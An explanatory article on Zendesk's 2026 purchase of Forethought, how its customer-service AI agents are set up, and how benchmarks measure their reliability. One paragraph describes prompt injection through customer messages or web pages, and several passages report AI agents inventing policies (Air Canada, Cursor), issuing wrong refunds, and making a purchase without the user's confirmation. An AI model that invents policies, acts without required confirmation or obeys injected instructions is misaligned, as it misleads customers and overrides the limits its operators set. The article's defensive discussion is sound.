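# Zendesk's acquisition of the AI customer service company Forethought

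## The two companies and the agreement of March 2026

Zendesk is a San Francisco company that makes software for customer service departments. On 11 March 2026 it agreed to buy Forethought, a smaller company in the same city that makes AI agents for customer service. These agents run on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and can talk with customers and take actions in a company's systems, such as issuing a refund. When it announced the agreement, Zendesk (2026) said it expected AI to handle more service interactions than humans before the end of the year, and presented the purchase as its way of leading that change. The sale was subject to regulatory approvals and other usual closing conditions, and Zendesk (2026) reported it complete on 26 March.

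Neither company disclosed the price. A Zendesk spokesperson said only that it was paying in cash and had never made a larger acquisition, according to The AI Economy's *Zendesk Acquires Agentic Startup Forethought to Push Customer Service Towards Autonomous Agents* (2026).

The forecast is less precise than it sounds. Depending on the software, to "handle" a single request can mean anything from sending the customer a link to refunding their money.

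### One request for a refund

Suppose a shop charges extra and promises to deliver a parcel by Tuesday, but it arrives on Friday. That evening, the customer writes to ask for the delivery charge back.

The shop's service software opens a ticket, which is the record of this one request. The ticket holds the customer's message and everything that anyone at the shop later writes or does about it. It waits in a queue until a human agent picks it up: a person whose job is to answer customers. (The industry says "agent" for the person and for the software alike, so the adjective matters.)

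The human agent has to find out what the rule is and what happened to this order. The shop refunds the delivery charge on any parcel more than two days late, and this rule is on a page in its knowledge base, a collection of help articles and internal notes. The promised date is in the shop's order system, the actual delivery date is in the carrier's system, and the refund goes through a payment system. In many service departments, the human agent opens all of these in separate browser tabs and copies the order number between them. A shop with engineers to spare can instead connect them through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program read or change data in another. The two dates then appear beside the ticket, along with a button that issues the refund. Either way, the human agent compares the dates, issues the refund, writes a reply and closes the ticket. These steps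 can be written down as a procedure for the next person who handles a late parcel.

A scripted chatbot can take over very little of this. It follows a decision tree that someone at the shop drew up, with branches such as "Where is my order?" and "I want to return something". The customer picks the order branch and types in the number, and the chatbot replies that the parcel arrived on Friday, which is true but doesn't help. The tree has no branch for late parcels, so the chatbot can only show the menu again or pass the customer to a human agent.

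Other software drafts replies for human agents to send. Zendesk's version is Copilot. Before the human agent opens a ticket, Copilot matches the message to the late-delivery policy and writes a reply that offers the refund. The human agent corrects the draft if necessary and sends it. The version that Zendesk (2025) announced in March 2025 can also run procedures in other systems on the human agent's behalf. Tom Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, put the usual gain in efficiency at around 20 percent in an interview for The Letter Two's *Zendesk's New AI Resolution Platform Aims to Tackle Customer Service's Biggest Question*. The figure comes from the company selling the product, but such a modest gain is plausible because a person still has to look at every ticket.

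An AI agent handles a customer's request without a human employee. Suppose the customer writes, in these or other words, "it came three days late and I'd like my delivery fee back". The software classifies this as a refund request rather than a tracking question and asks for the order number if it is missing. It then looks up the promised and actual delivery dates through the order system's API, checks them against the policy, triggers the refund and tells the customer. SiliconANGLE's *Zendesk announces deal to acquire customer support AI startup Forethought* (2026) describes Forethought's product in similar terms. The software takes in a company's old tickets, help articles and internal documents. It interprets each incoming request, retrieves relevant information and determines whether it can resolve the request alone. Typical jobs include order tracking, password resets and appointment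 scheduling.

If it can't, the AI agent hands the conversation to a human agent, which is called an escalation. Our shop would want one if, say, the carrier's records showed that the parcel never arrived. An escalation works well only if a good record of the conversation goes with it. Eggemeier gave The Letter Two an example of the problem Zendesk wanted to fix. He was rebooking a missed connection with an airline's chatbot when he lost internet access. After he landed, the chatbot had no record of the conversation, and neither did the human agent he finally reached.

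Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do. A chatbot's mistake wastes a few minutes of the customer's time, and a human agent can catch a bad draft before sending it. When an AI agent misapplies the refund policy, the money has already been paid out, and the same mistake will recur on every similar ticket until somebody notices. A less visible failure occurs when the AI agent politely explains the policy, the customer gives up, and the ticket closes with the problem unsolved.

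### Zendesk

Mikkel Svane, Alexander Aghassipour and Morten Primdahl started Zendesk in Copenhagen in 2007. According to a company timeline (Zendesk, 2021), it was based in San Francisco in 2009, with ten people and 1,000 customers. It had more than 42,000 customers when it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2014, and more than 112,000 by 2021, when its revenue was running at $1.1 billion a year. Zendesk sold its software by the seat, meaning a licence for one human agent, so its income grew with the number of people its customers employed to answer tickets. That model fits poorly with the company's current prediction that AI will answer most of them.

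Zendesk's years on the stock market ended badly for shareholders. In February 2022 a group of private equity firms, which buy companies with money pooled from investors, offered between $127 and $132 a share for the company. Zendesk's board rejected the offer because it thought the price significantly undervalued the company. The bid was worth up to $16 billion according to Euronews (2022), or $17 billion according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026). Activist investors, including the hedge fund Jana Partners, already wanted the board to give up a $3.9 billion plan to buy the owner of the survey company SurveyMonkey.

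Software shares then fell. Zendesk's stock had closed at $114.18 on the day the company disclosed the rejected bid. By late June, an offer of $77.50 a share was about 34% above the last closing price, according to the announcement by Permira (2022), one of the buyers. That puts the closing price at roughly $58, about half its February level. The board accepted the offer, and Zendesk (2022) completed the sale on 22 November 2022, to a group led by the private equity firms Hellman & Friedman and Permira, at a value of about $10.2 billion. Sources disagree about the total value of the February bid, so the price per share is the safer comparison. Shareholders received about 40% less per share than the board had refused nine months earlier.

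Svane was still chief executive when the company agreed to the sale. Within a week of the sale's completion, Eggemeier (2022) wrote to customers in *Our North Star* as a board member and interim chief executive. He has run the company since.

Under him, Zendesk bought much of its AI. CMSWire's *Zendesk unveils autonomous AI workforce at Relate 2026* lists acquisitions starting in January 2024 with Klaus, whose software checks the quality of service conversations. Later ones include Local Measure for telephone service, HyperArc for analytics and, in December 2025, Unleash, which searches a company's internal documents for answers. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* reports more than fifteen acquisitions since Zendesk went private.

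In March 2024, Zendesk agreed to buy Ultimate, a Finnish maker of AI agents. Zendesk (2024) advertised Ultimate's agents as able to automate up to 80 percent of support requests. Computer Weekly's *Zendesk to acquire Forethought in major agentic AI play* notes that they became the basis for Zendesk's own AI agents. Zendesk had therefore already been in the AI agent business for two years when it agreed to buy Forethought.

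In March 2025 Zendesk put these pieces under one name, the Resolution Platform. The suite joins AI agents and Copilot to four other things:

- a store of a company's service knowledge, which can draw on sources outside Zendesk
- tools for connecting other systems, so that an AI or human agent can act in them
- controls that show administrators how an AI agent interpreted a request and why it chose its response
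- quality checks that score every conversation, whether a person or an AI agent conducted it

The platform partly repackaged earlier products. Lisa Kant, a marketing executive at Zendesk, told The Letter Two that it was the culmination of several years of products. At launch, the new AI agents, the tool for building them and the reasoning controls were open only to customers in an early access programme.

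In November 2026 Zendesk introduced a platform under another name, the Outcome AI Platform, which includes plans that charge for results instead of seats.

### Forethought

SiliconANGLE and one founder's conference biography at Machine Learning Week say Forethought started in 2017, whereas the company's own statements say it launched in 2018. Both may be right, since a startup can exist for months before it shows anyone a product. The Next Web's *Zendesk acquires Forethought in its biggest deal in two decades* (2026) names two founders, Deon Nicholas and Sami Ghoche. An early investor's post, K9 Ventures' *What you didn't know about TechCrunch Disrupt Winner Forethought AI* (2018), names a third, Colm Doyle. Three seems the better count, because the post was written while all three worked there. In 2025, Forethought gave its total funding as $115 million, while SiliconANGLE and The AI Economy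 both give $117 million.

The founders' backgrounds partly explain the first product, a search tool for human agents. Nicholas, a Canadian, was a competitive programmer who had worked at the data storage company Pure Storage. Ghoche, from Lebanon, wrote a thesis at Harvard on sorting text documents into groups and then worked at LinkedIn. Doyle, from Ireland, had spent his career in enterprise search, which helps employees find things in their company's files. The tool won the $100,000 prize at the September 2018 Startup Battlefield, a pitching contest that the news site TechCrunch runs at its Disrupt conference, according to *Announcing Forethought* by Village Global, another investor.

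Accounts from 2018 describe Forethought's product as a tool to help human support agents. K9 Ventures wrote that it could make a support team 20 to 30 percent more productive for a tenth of the cost of hiring enough people to get the same gain, and Village Global wrote that it could make agents up to 30 percent more efficient. In the late parcel example, the 2018 product would have found the refund policy and left the rest of the work to the human agent. The Next Web describes the 2018 pitch as AI that would handle customer service conversations on its own, but the accounts from that year don't support this.

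Forethought's software gradually took over more of the work of customer service. In September 2019 the company launched Agatha Predictions, which labelled incoming tickets and routed them to the right people (Forethought, 2019). About two years later, Henry Ward, chief executive of the financial software company Carta, praised the product in a Forethought statement, still for helping his human agents reply faster. The software began handling tasks itself in 2023 with Autoflows, in which a company gives an AI agent a written policy and a set of permitted actions. A version for telephone calls followed in March 2025.

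Ghoche, previously Forethought's chief technology officer, had become chief executive in 2024. Nicholas stayed on as president and executive chairman. The heading of his company profile, *Deon Nicholas*, now lists him as co-founder and adviser.

In 2025 Forethought raised another $25 million in a round led by the investment firm Blue Cloud Ventures. Its customers at that point included Upwork, Grammarly, Airtable and Datadog. (The AI Economy also lists UPS, but Forethought's own list has Roadie, a delivery company that UPS owns.) In the body of its funding statement, Forethought wrote that it "supports" more than a billion customer interactions a month. The company description at the end says that its AI agents "resolved billions of monthly support issues", a much bigger claim for which the statement gives no evidence. Andrew Ofstad, a co-founder of Airtable, gave a more useful figure in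 the same statement. He said that Forethought's AI agent resolved over 60% of the issues that Airtable's users brought to it, which means that roughly four in ten needed another answer even at a customer satisfied enough to appear in a press release.

### What Zendesk said it would gain

Forethought had always worked on top of other companies' ticket software. In 2018 K9 Ventures was already recommending it to teams that used Zendesk, Salesforce or Front, so Zendesk was buying an add-on to its own product that also served its competitors' customers. Zendesk promised that existing customers would see no interruption and that new ones could buy Forethought's agents without using Zendesk's platform. It also said the purchase would bring its own product plans forward by more than a year.

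It named five capabilities that the combined product would have:

- Specialised agents. Zendesk planned separate AI agents for companies that sell to other companies, for companies that sell to consumers, and for employers whose own staff need help. Staff requests are things like access to a system, a new laptop or the paperwork for a new colleague, to take examples from Salivio (2026), in *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks*.
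- Self-improvement. The software would search past conversations for requests that the AI agent could not finish, write a new procedure for them and test it before putting it to use. If the shop had no procedure for late parcels and customers kept asking, the software would draft one. Zendesk already had a name for learning from past conversations, the Resolution Learning Loop, and Forethought's technology was to extend it.
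- Autonomous workflows. An AI agent would work out for itself the order of steps in a complicated request and then carry them out, where today an administrator often has to lay the steps out in advance.
- Voice. AI agents would take phone calls from start to finish, including difficult ones.
- Work in systems without APIs. If the shop's payment system is old and has no API, the AI agent would open it in a browser, log in, click and type, as a human agent does.

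Forethought already sold products for the last two. Its phone agent was a year old, and the company had also launched Browser Agent, which works in any system that opens in a browser. Forethought's *Browser agents are now available* gives issuing refunds and changing a customer's plan as examples. In *Forethought embeds AI agent into browser to access legacy apps*, Antoine Nasr, Forethought's head of AI, acknowledged that Browser Agent is significantly slower than an API and recommended it for the many older applications that don't have one.

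Zendesk put self-improvement in the headline of its 11 March announcement and in the subheading of its 26 March announcement. The second announcement is unclear about when customers would get this capability. In the opening sentence, Zendesk said it could offer self-improving agents "immediately", but two paragraphs later it said customers would have access to Forethought's agents "soon".

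## Setting up a Forethought agent and giving it work

Only one part of Forethought's software talks to customers. This is Solve, the AI agent itself, which answers questions and carries out requests by chat, email, phone and other channels. Zendesk lists the main tools around it as add-ons:

- Discover searches past tickets and conversations for common requests and missing help articles.
- Triage works out what each ticket is about and how urgent it is, then sends it to the right team.
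- Assist is a browser extension for human agents. Like Zendesk's own Copilot, it suggests next steps and drafts replies.
- Agent QA (for "quality assurance") scores human agents' replies on things like grammar, empathy and whether they solved the problem.
- AI QA scores conversations between customers and the AI agent.

Both QA tools score conversations against criteria the company can edit. They can cover every conversation, while a supervisor has time to read only a few. But the scores come from AI too, so somebody should still read a sample of the conversations.

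### From old tickets to a first Autoflow

An administrator at our shop would start by connecting Forethought to the systems that hold the shop's past tickets, help articles and customer records. Forethought advertises more than 70 ready-made connections.

The old tickets show what customers ask for and how they word it. The industry calls what a customer wants an "intent". "Where is my parcel?" and "it's Friday and still nothing" have the same intent, although they share almost no words. "My parcel came on Friday, can I have the delivery fee back?" has a different one. According to Forethought, Solve first detects the intent and then picks a matching Autoflow or help article. If it gets the intent wrong, the steps that follow will be wrong too. The administrator can write Autoflows or have Discover draft them from the old tickets.

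Before Autoflows, the administrator would have used Workflow Builder, which required a step-by-step workflow for each intent. Forethought added it to Solve in June 2022, according to destinationCRM's *Forethought Adds Workflow Builder to Solve* (2022). Forethought's *End of Manual Workflows Unlocks Autonomous Agent Capabilities* (2023) introduced Autoflows, in which the administrator describes the desired outcome in plain language and the software works out the steps. Forethought said this would take minutes instead of days, and Nicholas promised that support teams would "never have to build a manual workflow again". Upwork reported up to 27% higher customer satisfaction where it had replaced "select" workflows, but that figure is the best result from cases Upwork chose.

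Forethought's *AI Mastery Series* (2026), a customer webinar, taught how the design of an Autoflow's policy affects the AI agent's reliability. Its announcement called clear structure and "explicit control language" essential as workflows become more complex. Administrators no longer have to draw every branch, but they must write rules that a language model will interpret consistently.

### The late-parcel refund, written out

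For the shop's refund rule, the policy might look like this. (The wording is an illustration, not Forethought's.)

1. Use this policy when a customer asks for the delivery charge back because a parcel arrived late.
2. Find the order. If the customer has not given an order number, ask for it. If they don't have it, ask for the email address they ordered with. If that finds nothing either, pass the conversation to a human agent.
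3. Count the calendar days from the promised date to the delivery date. If there are more than two, refund the delivery charge to the original payment method and tell the customer the amount.
4. Never refund more than $20. If the charge was higher, pass the conversation to a human agent.
5. Exception: if the customer changed the delivery address after ordering, do not refund the charge. Explain why, and offer a human agent if the customer objects.

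The word "calendar" matters because a parcel promised for Friday that arrives on Monday is three calendar days late but only one working day late. A new employee who wasn't sure which was meant would ask a colleague. A language model will probably apply one reading without mentioning the ambiguity, and may apply the other for the next customer.

The administrator then attaches the actions the AI agent may take. This policy needs three: look up an order, look up a delivery date and issue a refund. Forethought's *Action Builder*, a help page written for the older workflows, explains how to set up an action. The administrator enters the API's address, the values to send and, where the API requires one, an access token, which works like a password. They send a test request, choose which parts of the response to keep (the delivery date, say) and name the action. The software saves the action only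 if the API has returned a valid response. An AI agent with no action for cancelling orders can't cancel one through an API, whatever the customer writes.

The customer may have no order number but remember that the parcel was a blue lamp. The model prompts the customer for an email address and uses it to call the order lookup. Ordinary code in the order system returns the customer's orders, and the model picks out the one for the lamp. Once the model determines that a refund is due, it calls the refund action, and code in the payment system moves the money.

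This design can go wrong at the $20 limit. If the limit appears only in the policy, the model will usually follow it. If an engineer also adds code to the refund action that rejects larger amounts, the limit will always hold. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI agents in customer service, includes both kinds of rule in its simulated companies. The API returns an error when the AI agent tries to use a payment method that isn't on the customer's profile. There is no such check on the airline's baggage allowance, so the AI agent has to work out how many bags to charge for from the customer's membership and cabin class, then enter the number itself.

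The refund policy divides up in the same way:

| Rule | What the language model does | What code can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a late-delivery refund | Interprets the message | Nothing |
| The order must exist | Asks for the number or email address | Rejects an order that doesn't exist or belongs to someone else |
| More than two days late | Reads the dates and counts, unless code does it | Counts the days and blocks the refund if there are too few |
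| No more than $20 | Follows the instruction, usually | Rejects a larger refund |
| No refund after a change of address | Explains the refusal | Blocks refunds on such orders |
| One refund per order | Nothing, because the policy doesn't mention it | Rejects a second refund |

The last row is a rule that the policy's author forgot to include. A human agent would probably refuse to refund the same charge twice even without a written rule. A language model might too, but the shop shouldn't rely on that.

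A decision tree could apply the same policy. The customer would choose "refund for a late parcel" from a menu and type in the order number. The tree would then check the dates, the amount and the address, with a branch for each result, and could issue the refund through the same API. It would never refund $25. But it couldn't use the blue lamp, deal with two late parcels in one message, or tell a customer whether the money will arrive before Thursday, unless somebody had added a branch for that case.

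The shop can get most of the benefits of both by building the tree's checks into the actions and letting the model handle the conversation, but this takes an engineer's time. A company without an engineer can write the limit into the policy in a minute, but may not realise how much weaker that is than a check in the action.

### Testing, going live and handing over

One successful test of the Autoflow proves little, because the model can treat the same request differently next time. A better test uses old tickets where the right answer is known, including some where the right answer is no. The administrator should run each ticket several times and vary the wording.

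In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer service and general assistant tasks. Most models coped well when a tool failed or an API returned its data in a new format, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. The Princeton group suggests that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an AI agent must reach in a trial before it deals with real customers.

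Solve can go live in chat, email, phone calls, text messages and Slack. A company can also build it into its own interface, which Forethought calls Headless. Forethought gives a median of under 30 days to go live, but on the same page it says that customers typically launch "within days". The 30-day figure is safer for planning. Connecting a help centre may well take only days, but the refund action needs someone with access to the payment system.

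The refund policy already calls for escalation when no order is found, the charge is over $20 or the customer objects. The shop also needs a rule that applies everywhere, for customers who ask for a person. Forethought says Triage takes over when Solve can't resolve a request or the customer wants a human agent. It tags the ticket by urgency, language and the customer's mood and puts it in the right queue. Solve passes on the conversation so far, and Assist then guides the human agent through the same Autoflow that Solve used.

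Triage and Assist are add-ons, so a company that buys only Solve should check where its escalated tickets will go and who will read them. If nobody is working overnight, the AI agent needs an instruction to tell the customer when to expect a reply.

### When the old system has no API

If the shop's payment system has no API, the administrator can use Browser Agent, which Forethought launched in October 2025. *Forethought Launches Browser Agent, Pushes the Boundaries of Agentic CX Automation* (Stone, 2025) describes how it changes a customer's subscription, a task that might require a human agent to click through five pages. A workflow triggers Browser Agent, which signs in to the billing system, finds the customer's record, changes the plan, checks that the change went through and notifies the customer.

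Forethought named five controls, and each covers a different risk:

- A list of allowed domains keeps Browser Agent off all other websites. It doesn't prevent a wrong refund on a permitted one.
- Encryption protects the stored passwords from theft. What Browser Agent can do after logging in depends on the account, so the shop should give it one with few rights.
- At an approval checkpoint, Browser Agent waits for a person to confirm the next step. This is the best protection against a costly mistake, but it brings back some of the human work that the software was meant to remove.
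- Simulation lets the administrator test a workflow before using it for real.
- Session records show what Browser Agent did, which helps to find a mistake afterwards.

An API connection, where one exists, is better in most respects. It is faster, as Forethought concedes, because one request replaces several page loads. It also tends to break less often, because software companies usually document their APIs and announce changes to them, whereas a web page's layout can change without notice. Errors are easier to catch too, because an API normally rejects a request with a missing value, while a web page will accept a click on the wrong customer's record.

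The biggest difference for our shop is in enforcing the $20 limit. With an API, the shop's engineer can put the check between the AI agent and the payment system. If the agent uses a browser, the old system must already have the limit. Otherwise, the shop depends on the model following the policy or on a person approving each refund.

Forethought justified the product by saying that only 24% of enterprise systems are accessible through APIs, but its announcement cited no source. Stone attributes the number to a 2025 report by Postman, which makes API tools, while another trade report gives it as Forethought's own estimate. Even if the number is right, it is a share of systems, not of requests, and a shop's most common requests may need only the few systems that have APIs. Upwork, the customer Forethought quoted about Browser Agent, said it was "interested in" the product and gave no results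 from using it.

### How failures reach customers

The best-known way that service chatbots fail is by inventing a policy. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in his family, to buy a ticket and claim a reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's real policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

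Cursor, an AI code editor, had a similar problem in April 2025. The program was logging some customers out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to ask why, the company's AI support agent replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. The answer spread online, and several customers said they were cancelling before a co-founder corrected it.

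Both answers sounded like decisions a company might make, so the customers had no reason to doubt them. Forethought claims its software verifies facts before responding, "eliminating errors". Checking an answer against the help articles should catch some made-up answers, but no product built on a language model can honestly promise to eliminate them. The Air Canada case also shows that a chatbot can give a wrong answer even when it links to a correct help page.

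A wrong action can do harm even if everything the AI agent says is true. The agent might refund the price of the lamp instead of the delivery charge. Rabanser and colleagues tested models in simulated customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules overall, and serious violations were rare. The paper also cites a real case in which OpenAI's Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

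Some customers can't get through to a person. The cause may be a setting, such as an instruction to try several more answers before escalating, a queue that nobody reads, or a repeated misunderstanding. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes phone calls in which a customer says "yes" to confirm a cancellation, background noise drowns it out, and the AI agent keeps asking. If the customer hangs up, the record may look much like that of someone who got what they wanted.

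Customers can also write hostile text worded as an instruction to the AI agent. Such text can also appear in an attached file or on a web page that Browser Agent opens. It can work because a language model receives the shop's policy and the customer's message as the same kind of text and doesn't always distinguish between them. Telling the agent in the policy to ignore such attempts helps but isn't a guarantee. Limits in code still apply, so someone who talks the AI agent into a refund gets at most $20, and only once per order.

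### The τ-bench tests

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") has grown into a family of public tests for service agents. It comes from Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service and so competes with Zendesk. The scores below belong to language models in a fairly plain set-up. They don't measure Forethought's product, which adds its own software around a model.

In the original test, Yao and colleagues created an online shop and an airline, each with a database, a written policy and a set of API actions. One language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions, and another plays the AI agent. In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will settle for whichever saves the most money if only one is possible. The agent passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contained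 the necessary information. It can pass even if it issued the return without asking the customer to confirm, as it should have.

In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves, such as turning off airplane mode. Scores fell by around 20 points when the AI agent had to guide a customer through these steps instead of doing everything itself. The best models have since improved and now complete about 85% of tasks across the shop, airline and phone company in text conversations, according to Sierra's *τ-voice* from spring 2026.

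*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) is a harder test and closer to what a Forethought customer would set up. It gives an AI agent 97 tasks and a bank's 698 help articles and internal documents. The agent has to find the rules in the documents, and some of its permitted actions appear nowhere else. For instance, a customer who has lost a wallet may ask to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When the researchers provided the right documents at the start, the best score was only 39.7%, so the models had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them.

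These tasks are much harder than a delivery refund because the average one requires nearly 19 documents and more than nine actions. Scores have risen quickly. Barres, a co-author, reported 37.4% in May 2026, and Qwen3.8 Max now ranks first with 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In September the company replaced the banking test in its overall index with one covering a wider range of office work, including customer support. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% there with credit for partly finished tasks, but the more relevant figure for a customer who wants a refund is the 41.6% of tasks it finished completely and without breaking a rule.

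Phone calls add problems of their own. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the shop, airline and phone company tasks into simulated calls. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% of them with clear speech and no interruptions, and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Accents hardly affected Google's model but lowered xAI's score by 38%. The most damaging mistakes came early in the call, because an AI agent that misheard a name or an email address couldn't verify the customer, and everything after that failed. Under our refund policy, the agent finds the order by its number or the customer's email address. Both are easy to mishear, so on the phone the shop would do better to identify customers by the number they call from, where it can.

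Voice models have improved even faster than text models. According to Sierra, xAI's latest model had reached 67% on this test by April 2026, up from 30% for the best model in August 2025. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured only 52.1% for the same model. I would not read much into either number alone.

The 15-point gap suggests that results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the calls. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported task success rates of 94.7% and 91.5% for the two leading models in its Speech Agent Arena, but that is a different test, so the figures aren't comparable.

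The whole family has two known weaknesses. One is that some tasks contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24. Sierra released corrections in March 2026. The other weakness is that the simulated customer makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the model playing the customer made mistakes in 40% of the original shop conversations, and serious ones in 12%. They cut these rates to 16% and 6% in the phone company tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins for real ones. A high score therefore justifies trying a model on the shop's own tickets but can't replace that trial.

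### Nine successes in ten

If an AI agent handles a late-parcel refund correctly 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it gets eight in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In a week when eight customers ask a shop for this refund, the agent will more likely than not make at least one mistake.

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, written pass^k: the chance that an AI agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. To estimate it, they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

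$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if nine of ten runs succeed, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so the estimated chance of two successes in a row is 80%.

GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. The banking test shows the same pattern, with 25.5% for one attempt and at most 13.4% for four in a row, where equally hard tasks would have given less than 1%.

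An administrator may need to treat two AI agents with the same 90% average success rate very differently. If one always succeeds at nine kinds of request and always fails at the tenth, repeated testing will reveal the tenth, and the shop can send those requests straight to human agents. If the other fails one time in ten at every kind of request, no escalation rule based on the kind of request will help, so the shop needs checks in code or a person to approve the costly steps.

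Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running every task five times. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the AI agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability also includes robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures. It improved only a little over 24 months of releases, though more in customer service than in general assistant tasks.

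According to the paper, an AI agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, yet be unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The same model could therefore be good enough to draft refund replies in Forethought's Assist but not to issue refunds in Solve.

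## Improving an agent from past conversations

If a shop's AI agent keeps mishandling late parcels, someone can read the conversations, find the rule that is wrong or missing, rewrite the policy and test it. When Zendesk bought Forethought, it promised AI agents that would do this themselves. How useful this is depends on what changes when an agent "learns".

### Weights, text and memory

One possibility is to train the language model further on the shop's conversations. This would change its weights, the billions of numbers that its maker adjusts during training and that shape its behaviour. Nobody could then look up what the model had learned about late parcels, or remove only that knowledge.

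An agent can also improve without a change to the model's weights if the model gets different text to read, such as a new help article or a corrected refund policy. An administrator can check, edit or delete that text.

The software could also store records of earlier cases and look up similar ones when a request comes in. If a refund satisfied the last customer whose lamp came late, the AI agent might offer one to the next. These records are easier to inspect than a model's weights, but a busy shop would soon have more of them than anyone could read.

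In its account of how it handles AI and data, Zendesk says that it never uses customer data to train the language models it gets from other companies, which rules out changing their weights that way. It also has its own models, which it may train on a customer's data if the customer allows it. Zendesk describes these as producing labels instead of text, such as predictions of what someone contacting support wants or what mood they are in. In May 2026 Zendesk (2026) described its whole platform as "trained on roughly 20 billion ticket interactions". That probably refers to the labelling models, since the two data policies leave few other possibilities, but Zendesk didn't specify.

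An AI agent's model can also change for reasons unrelated to the shop. OpenAI (2025), whose models powered the AI agents Zendesk was then piloting, reported that Zendesk could evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours. If the AI agent does better in June than in May, the improvement may come entirely from a better model and not from anything the agent learned from the shop's customers.

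For memory, the nearest thing Zendesk has announced is Context Graph, which was in early access in May. It stores past analyses and the reasoning behind them so that later recommendations improve. It serves people who study service data, and Zendesk has not described an AI agent that looks up how it handled earlier customers. (Its AI agents do keep the context when one customer moves from chat to email. That saves the customer from repeating themselves, but it teaches the agent nothing about the next customer.)

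The marketing is vaguer. Pearce (2026) wrote in *The Best AI Experiences Are Self-Improving* that with context and feedback, Zendesk's AI "can adjust how it thinks and responds", but did not explain how. Forethought's *Turn support data into actions* promises software that "trains on your data" and learns from every interaction, but the only changes it describes concretely are new Autoflows and new help articles.

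In both companies' products, the only learning that can be clearly identified is software proposing changes to written instructions. This is better for a shop than a model that retrains itself, because the shop can find and delete a bad instruction.

### Who does what in the loop

Zendesk calls the whole process the Resolution Learning Loop. *Zendesk Relate and the Autonomous Service Workforce*, a BCStrategies analyst's report from Zendesk's annual conference, describes it as finding where the AI failed, working out why, and feeding the lesson back into the company's knowledge. Shashi Upadhyay, who runs product and engineering at Zendesk, adds in *Meet the Zendesk Resolution Platform for autonomous service* (2026) that the lessons also go into workflows and automations.

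Suppose our shop has no late-parcel procedure yet, so its human agents deal with every such request. Going by Zendesk's help pages, the loop would run roughly as follows:

1. Software collects the conversations. For new procedures, Zendesk uses relevant tickets solved in the last 30 days, along with existing help articles.
2. Software scores them, on criteria that people choose. Zendesk's Quality Score is supposed to cover every conversation, but in May 2026 it had not yet reached early access.
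3. Software groups the tickets by what customers wanted, and picks the most common issues.
4. Software looks for what is missing. Zendesk's Knowledge copilot compares common issues with the help articles and recommends new ones. If the shop lacks an action, such as a way to issue refunds, a person has to connect it.
5. Software drafts a procedure. Zendesk produces up to three drafts a week for each of a company's brands.
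6. A person tests the draft, usually with software that plays the customer.
7. A person edits the draft if necessary and publishes it. Until then, it has no effect.
8. Software starts using it, but a person has to make sure that the right tickets carry the tag that switches it on.
9. Software counts how often the procedure comes up and how people respond to it. A person decides whether to keep it, change it or go back to an earlier version.

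Software reads the tickets and does most of the writing, and people decide what takes effect. This saves work because few supervisors could read a month of tickets every week, and correcting a rough draft is easier than writing from scratch.

In the third step, Zendesk bases its draft procedures on what customers ask most often, which may not be what the AI agent handles worst. A rare request that the agent handles badly every time, such as one about a parcel held at customs, could go without a procedure for a long time.

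Zendesk's *Using Knowledge copilot to generate and maintain your knowledge base* defines the three scores that an administrator sees in the fourth step. Coverage is the percentage of common issues that the help articles address. Freshness is the percentage of articles edited in the last six months. AI readability is the percentage of articles formatted to suit AI. Long, unstructured articles lower this score, as do articles with many images or links. None of the three scores measures whether an article is correct. An article that gives the wrong refund rule counts as fresh if someone at the shop fixed a typo in it yesterday.

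Knowledge copilot was still in early access in May. It can also draft a procedure on request, but it doesn't publish anything by itself.

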